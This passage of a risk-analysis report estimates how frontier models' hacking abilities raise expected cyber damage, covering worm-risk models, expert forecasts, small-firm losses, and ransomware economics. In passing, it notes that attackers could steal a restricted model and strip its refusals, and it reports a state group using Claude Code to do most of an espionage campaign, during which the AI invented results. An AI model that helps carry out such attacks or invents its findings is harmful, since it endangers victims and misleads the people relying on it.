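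| Attackers | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the other steps | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2, individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3, criminal groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4, states such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5, the most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

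Together, the five levels have about a 4% chance of producing a major worm in a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from states, which can make worms but rarely want to release them. Lone hackers are much more willing but lack the ability, so the model's estimate is very sensitive to AI that helps them.

Suppose AI raised OC2 attackers' chance of developing an elite exploit to 25% and changed nothing else. The yearly chance of a worm would rise from 4.2% to only 5.8%, because most of these attackers would still fail at the other steps. If AI also raised their chance of completing those steps from 8% to 50%, the yearly chance of a worm would reach about 14%. At $40 billion per attack, the added expected damage would be about $650 million a year in the first case and $4 billion in the second. The second case seems more realistic because, as Halstead and Righetti note, a model that is good at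 writing exploits would probably also be good at the other programming involved.

These results could be too low because the model treats all attackers at one level as equally capable. Under that assumption, 25% means a 25% chance that every OC2 hacker can develop an elite exploit. If each hacker instead had an independent 25% chance and ten were willing to attack, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them could do it. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate term.

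### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part. A second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters and four experts. Participants earned about $700 on average and received a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out Halstead and Righetti's own probability estimates.

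The survey compared a world without further AI progress to a hypothetical one in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Participants also had to assume that the AI models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | In the hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
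| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

In both groups' forecasts, the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage roughly triples. That increase alone adds at least $1 billion a year to expected damage according to the superforecasters, and at least $2.9 billion according to the experts. Both amounts are consistent with the $1 billion to $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti get from the risk model.

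The estimates for all worms are much higher. Superforecasters expect AI to add $23 billion a year in damage, and experts expect it to add $52 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider even the estimates without AI progress implausibly high, since the two major worms since 2009 imply an average of about $1 billion a year. Part of the gap may come from the small chance of extreme losses. Without AI progress, the median expert put the chance of worms causing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage at 0.095%. That adds between about $1 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage, depending on where in the range the loss falls. Most people would struggle to choose between estimates of 0.1% and 0.01%, but the choice could change the total by billions of dollars.

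Estimates differed more on who would attack. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one OC3 group would be willing to attack at 4%, compared with 60% for the median expert and 90% for the median superforecaster. For the most capable states, the figures were 3%, 35% and 5% respectively. If the survey medians replace Halstead and Righetti's estimates in the table above, the yearly chance of a major worm without any new AI rises from 4% to about 26% for superforecasters and 38% for experts. The historical rate is about 13%, but it is based on two worms that used exploits from the same leak.

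This disagreement affects how much safeguards would help. If lone hackers are the main danger, refusing their requests could prevent much of the damage. Refusals would do much less to stop a capable state, which may not need the model.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti asked about two alternatives to releasing a model for anyone to download. One was to keep the model on the company's servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and try to block jailbreaks. The other was to give defenders unrestricted access for four months, while the public had only the restricted version, and then let anyone download the unrestricted model. The defenders were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of professional bug hunters.

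The median participant in both groups expected each policy to reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. But individual estimates varied widely, and some people expected little effect. Many participants worried that skilled attackers would steal a restricted model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others, which would give lone hackers a way around the model's refusals.

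The safeguards question also assumed that freely downloadable models would stay no better than the best ones of August 2024, but they have improved a great deal since then. An attacker refused by one company's model can now switch to one of these free models, so safeguards probably prevent less damage than the participants expected.

Several participants doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. Even after defenders find a flaw and write a fix, users remain exposed until they install the update. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took roughly 100 days for half of users to do so. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% now install updates to widely used software within two weeks to three months. For that many users to be protected before attackers got the model, defenders would have to find and fix the flaws within about one to three and a half months.

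Because of the same delay, Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to raise the risk at first, even if it helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as they have it. The longer-term effect is less clear, since developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release new software.

### The estimates after Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview arrived a few months after the survey ended. During the survey, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. The median expert had not expected AI to give lone hackers the ability described in the hypothetical until the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster had expected it in about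 2029 or 2030.

Mythos has not clearly reached that level. Anthropic's researchers used it to make an exploit with most of the features of an elite one, but it targeted FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify. The researchers were also experts with large computing budgets, not moderately skilled hackers working alone. OpenAI's more recent Astra found a way to attack a widely used browser, but the attack probably wouldn't qualify either, because a victim normally has to visit a web page. Still, Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable version of Mythos without safeguards would meet their condition.

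The survey asked how much damage would follow if a condition were met, so progress in AI mainly makes the condition more likely and doesn't directly change the damage. The damage estimates may still be out of date, because participants had to imagine that something they expected years later would happen almost immediately. They might reasonably have assumed that AI was also advancing unexpectedly fast in other ways, and raised their estimates for that reason.

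The hypothetical also differs from what Anthropic did because it assumed that anyone could download the model. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations so that they could fix flaws. This limited release should have added less damage than an open release would have, but the survey can't show how much less.

The samples are too small for the exact numbers to be reliable. With four experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so replacing one expert could change it a lot. The experts were also a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The threefold increase in the chance of a $10 billion worm is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because experts and superforecasters estimated similar increases from different starting probabilities. But both groups had read the same summary, which presented elite exploits as the bottleneck,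 so their agreement is weaker evidence.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the damage limit. If a developer's limit were $1 billion a year in added expected damage, even the bottom of the $1 billion to $10 billion range would reach it. If the limit were $100 billion a year, the top of the range would be only a tenth of the limit. The developer would need a much better estimate to decide whether this ability is too dangerous only if the limit fell within that range, at $5 billion for example.

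## Many small losses compared with one large event

A worm might cause $10 billion in damage within days. Criminals could cause the same damage by taking $100,000 from each of 100,000 small businesses, without needing a worm or a rare exploit. Until now, robbing most of these businesses has not been worth a skilled hacker's time. AI could change that, although official figures do not yet show a clear rise in attacks on small firms.

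### Why small firms have been poor targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit

Because the last term is large, criminals have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich victim and using the same crude attack on as many people as possible. The formula also explains why they neglect software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less.

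Small firms are poor targets for both mass attacks and attacks tailored to a single victim. Each has its own mix of software and staff, so breaking in takes hours of skilled work, and a small firm can't pay an attacker much. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of attacks down. Many firms with old software and few security staff have survived only because nobody bothered to attack them.

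The smallest payment worth pursuing depends on three numbers:

smallest payment = (cost of an attempt ÷ chance that the victim pays) + cost of collecting

Suppose an extortion gang spends 150 hours of work on each attempt, at $100 an hour. One victim in ten pays, and collecting a payment costs $5,000. The gang needs at least $155,000 from each victim who pays to break even, so it would ignore firms that could afford only $100,000. If AI cut the work to 15 hours, the minimum would fall to $20,000. Attacking such firms would then bring an average profit of $8,000 per attempt, instead of a loss of $5,500.

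The cost could fall further. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that uses a language model to carry out a ransomware attack for about $0.70 per run. It contrasts this with average ransom payments of more than $2 million, which gangs obtained by concentrating on prominent victims. The $0.70 covers only the language model, and a real criminal also has to find a way into each network, absorb the cost of failed attempts and collect the money.

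AI doesn't need to be reliable to make such attacks profitable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if the model's mistakes spoil 10% of attempts, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value. A hospital or bank could rarely accept that error rate in its own software.

AI could also increase the loss from each attack by helping criminals work out what a victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A cheap language model found about twice as many passwords in the emails as conventional software did, but cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50. They considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that.

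### Negotiation, laundering and policing

Attackers would still face limits if break-ins became cheap. In the invented example, collecting each payment would still cost $5,000 even if hacking were free. If negotiating with a victim takes 50 hours and a gang has 2,000 hours a year for it, the gang can handle only 40 victims a year, however many networks it enters, and would do best to choose the 40 that can pay the most. Small firms become attractive in large numbers only if AI also takes over much of the negotiation, which seems plausible since most of it is written messages.

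Some crimes, such as business email compromise, involve no negotiation because the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. This is already the leading type of claim from small and medium-sized firms at the Australian insurer Emergence (Richardson, 2026, *Business email compromise dominates SME cyber claims*). The criminal still needs bank accounts to receive the money and a way to move it before the bank or police can freeze it. More thefts require more accounts, and each account gives investigators another chance to find the gang.

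Policing limits attacks in other ways. Murphy and Stone describe how investigators identify hackers from reused tools, working hours and other habits, and how governments sometimes restrain hackers at home to avoid trouble abroad. They expect AI to hide many of the clues investigators use. Small victims may also attract less police attention, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives as a reason for a gang to prefer them. But a gang that attacks 10,000 firms leaves far more evidence than one that attacks ten. If it uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer also has records.

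### How often small firms lose money, and how much

Small firms report fewer attacks than large ones. The table shows results from DSIT's latest survey of British businesses. DSIT counts an attack as a cybercrime only if it meets the legal definition.

| Size of firm | Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | Victim of a cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | 24% |
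| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% |

Part of the difference may be that larger firms are better at noticing attacks. For most victims, the cost is low. Among micro and small firms that noticed a breach or attack, 95% put the cost of the worst one at £4,000 (about $5,200) or less. Among medium and large firms that noticed one, 95% put it at £10,000 or less.

Averages are higher. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) reports a mean of £3,550 (about US$4,600) among British businesses whose worst breach cost anything. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25 factsheet for businesses and organisations* (2025) gives the average cost per cybercrime report as A$56,600 (about US$37,000) for small businesses, A$97,200 (about US$63,000) for medium ones and A$202,700 (about US$132,000) for large ones.

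The British and Australian averages differ partly because Australia's cybersecurity agency counts only victims who reported an incident. In Britain, only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach or attack reported their worst one to anyone outside the firm. If Australians tend to report only serious losses, the Australian average of A$56,600 is a reasonable estimate for a serious incident at a small firm but much too high for a typical one.

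Insurance claims also overrepresent serious losses. Coalition's average of $116,000 includes some larger policyholders, and NetDiligence's $264,000 covers every firm with revenue below $2 billion, so neither describes small businesses alone. An average of $100,000 is therefore plausible for an attack serious enough for an insurance claim, but it is about 20 times the British survey's mean.

A modest loss can be a large share of a small firm's revenue. A $37,000 loss is 7.4% of annual revenue for a shop with sales of $500,000, but only 0.4% for a manufacturer with sales of $10 million. If the shop normally keeps 5% of its revenue as profit, the loss equals almost a year and a half of profit.

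### Do most small firms close after an attack?

People often claim that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. They usually cite the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, which has said that the number did not come from its research.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the British data. DSIT estimates that 267,000 British businesses were victims of cybercrime in a year. If 60% of them had closed, about 160,000 businesses would have been lost, or 11% of British businesses with employees. Roughly a tenth of British businesses close each year for any reason, so cybercrime would have to have caused nearly all closures.

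Most attacks also cost a firm far too little to ruin it. Among businesses that suffered a cybercrime other than phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or revealing information), half put the cost at £250 or less. DSIT can interview only firms that still exist, so it would miss some of the worst cases. A severe attack may well close a firm with little cash and no insurance, but the 60% claim is not credible for small-business victims in general.

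### Two ways to reach the same expected damage

If each incident causes $100,000 in damage, 10,000 extra incidents a year add $1 billion, and a million add $100 billion. Raising the yearly chance of a $100 billion event by one percentage point also adds $1 billion in expected annual damage. The number of small incidents needed to match that increase depends heavily on the average loss per incident.

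| Average loss | Basis | Incidents to add $1 billion | Incidents to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,600 | British firms whose worst breach cost anything | 217,000 | 22 million |
| $37,000 | Reports by small Australian firms | 27,000 | 2.7 million |
| $100,000 | Round number | 10,000 | 1 million |
| $116,000 | Coalition's claims | 8,600 | 860,000 |

A count of attacks can't replace the average loss in this calculation. DSIT estimates that British businesses suffered 5.19 million cybercrimes in a year, and all but about 70,000 of them were phishing. Criminals could send twice as many phishing messages and cause little extra damage if most of the new ones failed.

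Governments and insurers would surely notice a million extra losses of $100,000, but they could easily miss 10,000. About 3% of British businesses suffered a cybercrime other than phishing, and the costliest tenth of these cases cost at least £5,000 each. Another 3% or so suffered fraud after a breach, and the costliest tenth of those cases cost at least £12,000 each. Together, that is at most about 9,000 businesses with losses of £5,000 or more. Scaling up by GDP, as Lukosiute and colleagues do, gives fewer than 300,000 worldwide. An extra million would more than quadruple that number, while an extra 10,000 would raise it by about 3%.

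Over ten years, 10,000 extra incidents a year would cost about $10 billion. In that time, the large event would have nearly a 10% chance of causing losses of $100 billion or more.

### Whether equal damage deserves an equal threshold

The simplest argument for treating both kinds of harm equally is that the victims lose the same amount of money in total. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that frameworks focused on single catastrophes may have a "blind spot" for cumulative harm. Their estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime is about 50 times what NotPetya cost. They think AI could plausibly add another $100 billion just by making existing methods more efficient.

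Small firms are also less able to protect themselves. DSIT found that 21% of micro businesses had a formal plan for responding to an attack, compared with 76% of large ones. Only 55% of small firms had any cyber insurance, down from 62% a year earlier. Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) reports that small and midsize American businesses have also been slow to buy cyber insurance.

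Risk aversion can justify a stricter threshold for many small losses than for one large event with the same total. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. A $100,000 loss for an owner with $500,000 then does about 12% more harm than the dollar amount suggests, while a $100 billion loss spread evenly across world output of about $110 trillion does only 0.05% more. A real catastrophe would not be spread evenly, since a long blackout, for example, would fall on one region and could kill people. But the size of a single loss is by itself a weak reason to treat it as worse than many small losses with the same total.

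A better argument for treating the two differently is that people can respond to small losses as they grow. Suppose a model adds $1 billion a month in thefts. If its developer notices after four months and prevents three-quarters of the thefts from then on, the year's damage is $6 billion instead of $12 billion. A model that adds 12 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion event has the same expected damage before any response, but there may be no losses to notice until the event happens.

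This argument depends on somebody noticing the losses in time. Worldwide totals are too unreliable for that, but investigators can spot particular campaigns. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate warned 340 organisations about flaws in a web-hosting program, which led to more than 60 confirmed incidents (Martin, 2026, *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). The developer must also be able to act on what it learns. It can ban users or block more requests if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

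Losses spread over time are also easier to recover from. Ten thousand incidents spread evenly over a year are about 27 a day worldwide, so victims can still find investigators, replacement equipment and working suppliers. If a worm hit the same firms in one weekend, many would wait weeks for help and lose more as a result. But Murphy and Stone worry about attackers using AI to attack many firms at once through a newly found flaw in a popular product, which could turn thousands of small losses into something close to a single event.

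Some people would leave small losses to a developer's ordinary misuse policy, which already covers scams. This makes sense for abilities that nearly every customer needs, such as writing a convincing email, because withholding the model would cost far more than banning the criminals who misuse it. But an ordinary policy may not require anyone to estimate total losses, which could reach $100 billion a year without triggering a review.

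Risks with equal expected damage seem to deserve equal scrutiny, but they may call for different safeguards. When the harm would come from many small losses, a developer could start with close monitoring and tighten restrictions if losses grow. When it would come from one large event, the developer needs strong safeguards before release, because it may not get a chance to correct a mistake. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs those safeguards in both cases, because it can't restrict the published copies later.

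### Whether AI has increased attacks so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the clearest public example of AI carrying out most of an attack. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

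If human labour were the only limit, automating 80% to 90% of the work would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results that the hackers had to check. The campaign also doesn't show that AI increased the number of attacks, since a state group could have attacked 30 organisations without it and would have considered such valuable targets worth the effort. Lukosiute and colleagues instead see the campaign as a sign that AI could raise the damage from each successful attack, because the hackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value.

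National statistics are mixed. The table compares the two most recent years for each measure.

| Measure | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| British businesses that noticed a breach or attack | 43% | 43% |
| British businesses that were victims of cybercrime | 20% | 19% |
| British businesses that had a ransomware attack | 3% | 1% |
| Cybercrime reports in Australia | 84,700 | 82,000 |
| Incidents handled by Australia's cybersecurity agency | 1,253 | 1,524 |
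| Complaints to the FBI | 859,532 | 1,008,597 |

The Australian incident figures, from Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026), show the largest percentage increase. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called AI "the defining force" in cyber threats over the year, but better detection could explain much of the increase. The Australian Signals Directorate sent almost 80% more warnings about possible attacks, according to its *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. Martin reports that these tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, while the total rose by 271. How much detection explains depends on how many incidents the agency's warnings uncovered the year before.

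The cost of each attack may be rising faster than the number of attacks. Medium-sized Australian firms lost 45% more per attack in 2025–26, according to Insurance Business' *AI will make cyber outages inevitable* (2026). If the agency used the same method as the year before, the average is now about A$141,000, or $92,000. But these averages are volatile. In 2024–25, the average rose by 219% for large firms and only 14% for small ones, and AI is unlikely to have affected the two so differently. In Britain, the share of breached businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, but DSIT did not attribute this to AI.

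Evidence from insurers also conflicts. Chubb's cyber claims from small and medium-sized businesses had their sharpest one-year rise in five years, according to Intelligent Insurer's *SME cyber claims post their sharpest single-year jump in five years*. Yet cyber insurance prices have kept falling even as American losses have grown (Rosanes, 2026, *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists*). Insurers that expected a surge in claims would have reason to raise prices, though competition may be stopping them.

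None of these figures measures how often attempted attacks succeed, and most describe a period before the strongest hacking models existed. DSIT finished its survey in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Australian figures cover the year to June 2026, before OpenAI released Astra.

The evidence that criminals use AI is stronger than the evidence that it has made them more successful. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that attackers often add AI to old methods and seldom gain fundamentally new abilities. British businesses told DSIT's interviewers that phishing seemed to have become easier for criminals, but the share of businesses that noticed phishing fell from 42% to 38% over two years. AI may have made the messages more convincing, so fewer people recognise them, or the businesses may be wrong that phishing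 has become easier.

The strongest statements about AI and hacking concern the future. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that attacks using powerful AI models could be only months away (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). The agencies and companies may know of attacks they have not disclosed, and models' improving hacking ability supports their concern. But their warnings are forecasts, not evidence that AI has already increased the damage to small firms.

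## Turning test results into expected damage

Damage limits are set in money, but most frontier safety frameworks don't explain how to estimate monetary damage from a hacking test result, which is a percentage of tasks solved. Making that estimate involves building scenarios and quantifying risk, which researchers have often done separately, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The scenario work has mostly been for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

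SaferAI and Anterola's group have each tried to link test results to expected damage for cybercrime as a whole, not only for one kind of attack such as a worm. Both had to fill large gaps with judgement.

### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts both among the few publications the field can build on.

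SaferAI's researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method into scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped scenarios that were unrealistic, repetitive or unlikely to gain much from AI. Nine remained, ranging from a hobbyist who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state that spies on other governments.

Each scenario uses the basic formula for expected damage but splits attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, giving four factors. The researchers estimated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. They took the stages from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it.

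The researchers linked AI capability to expected damage using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to get through a given stage with a model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. They repeated the question for harder tasks to see how each expert expected the chance of success to rise with the model's score. The experts answered similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

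For every question, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer turns each answer into a probability distribution, then runs many simulations. In each one, it draws one value for every factor, all from the same expert's distributions, and multiplies them to get a year's damage. The results form a range of possible damage.

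### A ransomware scenario worked through

Human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a gang of about ten professionals, at level OC3 on RAND's scale, breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in software exposed to the internet. The gang steals data, encrypts the firms' files and hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

SaferAI first estimated how many such gangs would exist without AI. It started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger group, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of the gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that group get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which SaferAI rounded to ten. At 200 attempts each, they make 2,000 attempts a year.

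| Stage | Central estimate | Low to high | Attacks remaining out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting and preparation | 100% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Getting in | 60% | 25%–90% | 1,200 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20%–90% | 600 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25%–90% | 420 |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70%–95% | 357 |
| Reaching other computers | 65% | 50%–80% | 232 |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75%–95% | 209 |
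| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80%–100% | 188 |
| Copying data out | 85% | 70%–90% | 160 |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60%–90% | 128 |
| Victim pays | 30% | 15%–50% | 38 |

At $100,000 each, 38 payments come to $3.8 million a year. The total damage would be higher, because all 128 firms would have to repair their systems and many would lose business. But each firm would have to lose about $7.8 million to bring the total to $1 billion, and their annual revenue is only $10 million to $50 million. The scenario covers about ten of 700 affiliates, so it would not reach a damage limit unless AI increased the damage enormously. SaferAI acknowledges that estimating total cyber risk would take many more scenarios.

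The central estimates are also slightly inconsistent. SaferAI considered several ways of estimating the number of attempts. One assumed that a gang needs about 12 ransoms a year to keep going, and that about 10% of attempts succeed technically. But the probabilities for the stages before payment multiply to only 6.4%, and only some victims then pay, so a gang that made 200 attempts would collect fewer than four ransoms. It would need more than 600 attempts to collect 12. Either gangs try more often than SaferAI assumes, they succeed more often, or they survive on fewer ransoms.

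Suppose an AI model raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 80% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 70%. These hypothetical improvements would nearly double the number of firms with encrypted files, from 128 to 239. If the model also let each gang make twice as many attempts, the number would reach 477.

### What the experts could and could not estimate

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then revised them after discussion with the others. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chances of success. One apparently overlooked the baseline figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

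Because the process took so much work, SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security professionals. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together widened the gap, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

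With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing by hobbyists. Neither benchmark tests phishing, so SaferAI had to assume that a model's ability to solve hacking puzzles is some indication of how well it can deceive people.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how SaferAI calculates the average for a quantity:

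average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is ten gangs, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If the expert keeps that best guess but narrows the range to between five and 15, the average falls to ten. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so expected damage could fall even where they expected AI to make no difference. This is a serious problem when losses have a heavy tail.

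SaferAI sensibly recommends against using its exact numbers to make decisions. The method is more useful for showing which stages of an attack matter. In the ransomware scenario, for instance, the simulated experts expected AI to have little effect on the 30% chance that the victim pays, which depends mainly on their money, backups and insurance.

### Scores on cyber ranges

Cybench has also become too easy. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, it treated 55% as the best score. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who rejected the benchmark for that reason. They used a cyber range instead, which is a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

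Their range, "The Last Ones", comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which no model released before 2026 completed. Anterola and colleagues use scores of two complete attacks in ten runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six in ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three in ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also scored three in ten at first, and scored six only when AISI tested a newer version of the model.

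Scores depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per run and found that performance would probably keep improving with more. A developer could therefore report that a model failed every run, even though an attacker could succeed with the same model by letting it process more tokens.

Harder ranges have followed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated one level lower, never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the result measures the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could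 do with them.

### From a range score to $68 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues convert a range score into added expected damage with this formula:

added expected damage = release multiplier × sum over attack types of (extra attempts × chance of success × loss per success)

In principle, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage, as in SaferAI's scenario. The table gives the calculation for a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview under ordinary public access, where the release multiplier is 1.

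| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware at small and medium-sized firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.3 billion |
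| Ransomware at larger companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft at larger companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of attack by the most advanced groups | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million–$10 billion | About $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use this total to derive a target for safeguards. To reduce the total from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

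Most of the estimated damage doesn't depend on the range test. The range score determines only the two 60% figures, which account for $18 billion. If a model failed all ten runs, the total would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion reference. If it succeeded in all ten, the total would be $79.9 billion.

Even the 60% is probably too high as a chance of success against real companies, because The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network. If attackers get in 60% of the time, as in SaferAI's scenario, their overall chance of success is 36% and the total falls to $60.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues also multiply SaferAI's stage estimates and get 8.4%, about a seventh of the range score, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion. They do not resolve the conflict between the two methods.

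A different omission makes the total too low. The calculation counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible, but not any increase in how often existing criminals succeed. A phishing gang that already makes thousands of attempts would presumably use the model too. If the higher success rates in the first six rows also applied to existing attempts, they would add $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion.

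### Which inputs are guesses

The range scores and GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year come from outside sources. Anterola and colleagues chose nearly all the other inputs themselves, and say so. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack, picking numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that produce that total. Changing the figures for one type of attack means changing another's to keep the total the same, so they assumed, rather than found, that phishing and other common crimes dominate the losses.

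The table of baseline damage also divides up GovAI's full $500 billion as if it were all losses from successful attacks, but about $100 billion of it is what organisations spend on defence. Every result scales with the baseline, so removing defence spending would lower the added damage from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

The number of extra attempts AI causes may matter most. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases attempts by 20% for phishing, 10% to 15% for most other crimes and 5% or less for the most advanced attacks. Doubling these percentages would have doubled the added damage. A cyber range can't determine how many extra attempts there will be, because it measures what happens once somebody has decided to attack.

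Anterola and colleagues make only one firm claim about the total, that releasing such a model publicly would add more than $1 billion in damage a year. This holds across GovAI's whole range for the baseline, which gives added damage of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The claim is probably right, but it requires an increase of only 0.2% on the $500 billion baseline, while the central estimate is almost 14%. A developer with a $100 billion limit on added damage could not tell from this calculation whether the model was safe to release, because the range includes that limit.

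### How much restricted release helps

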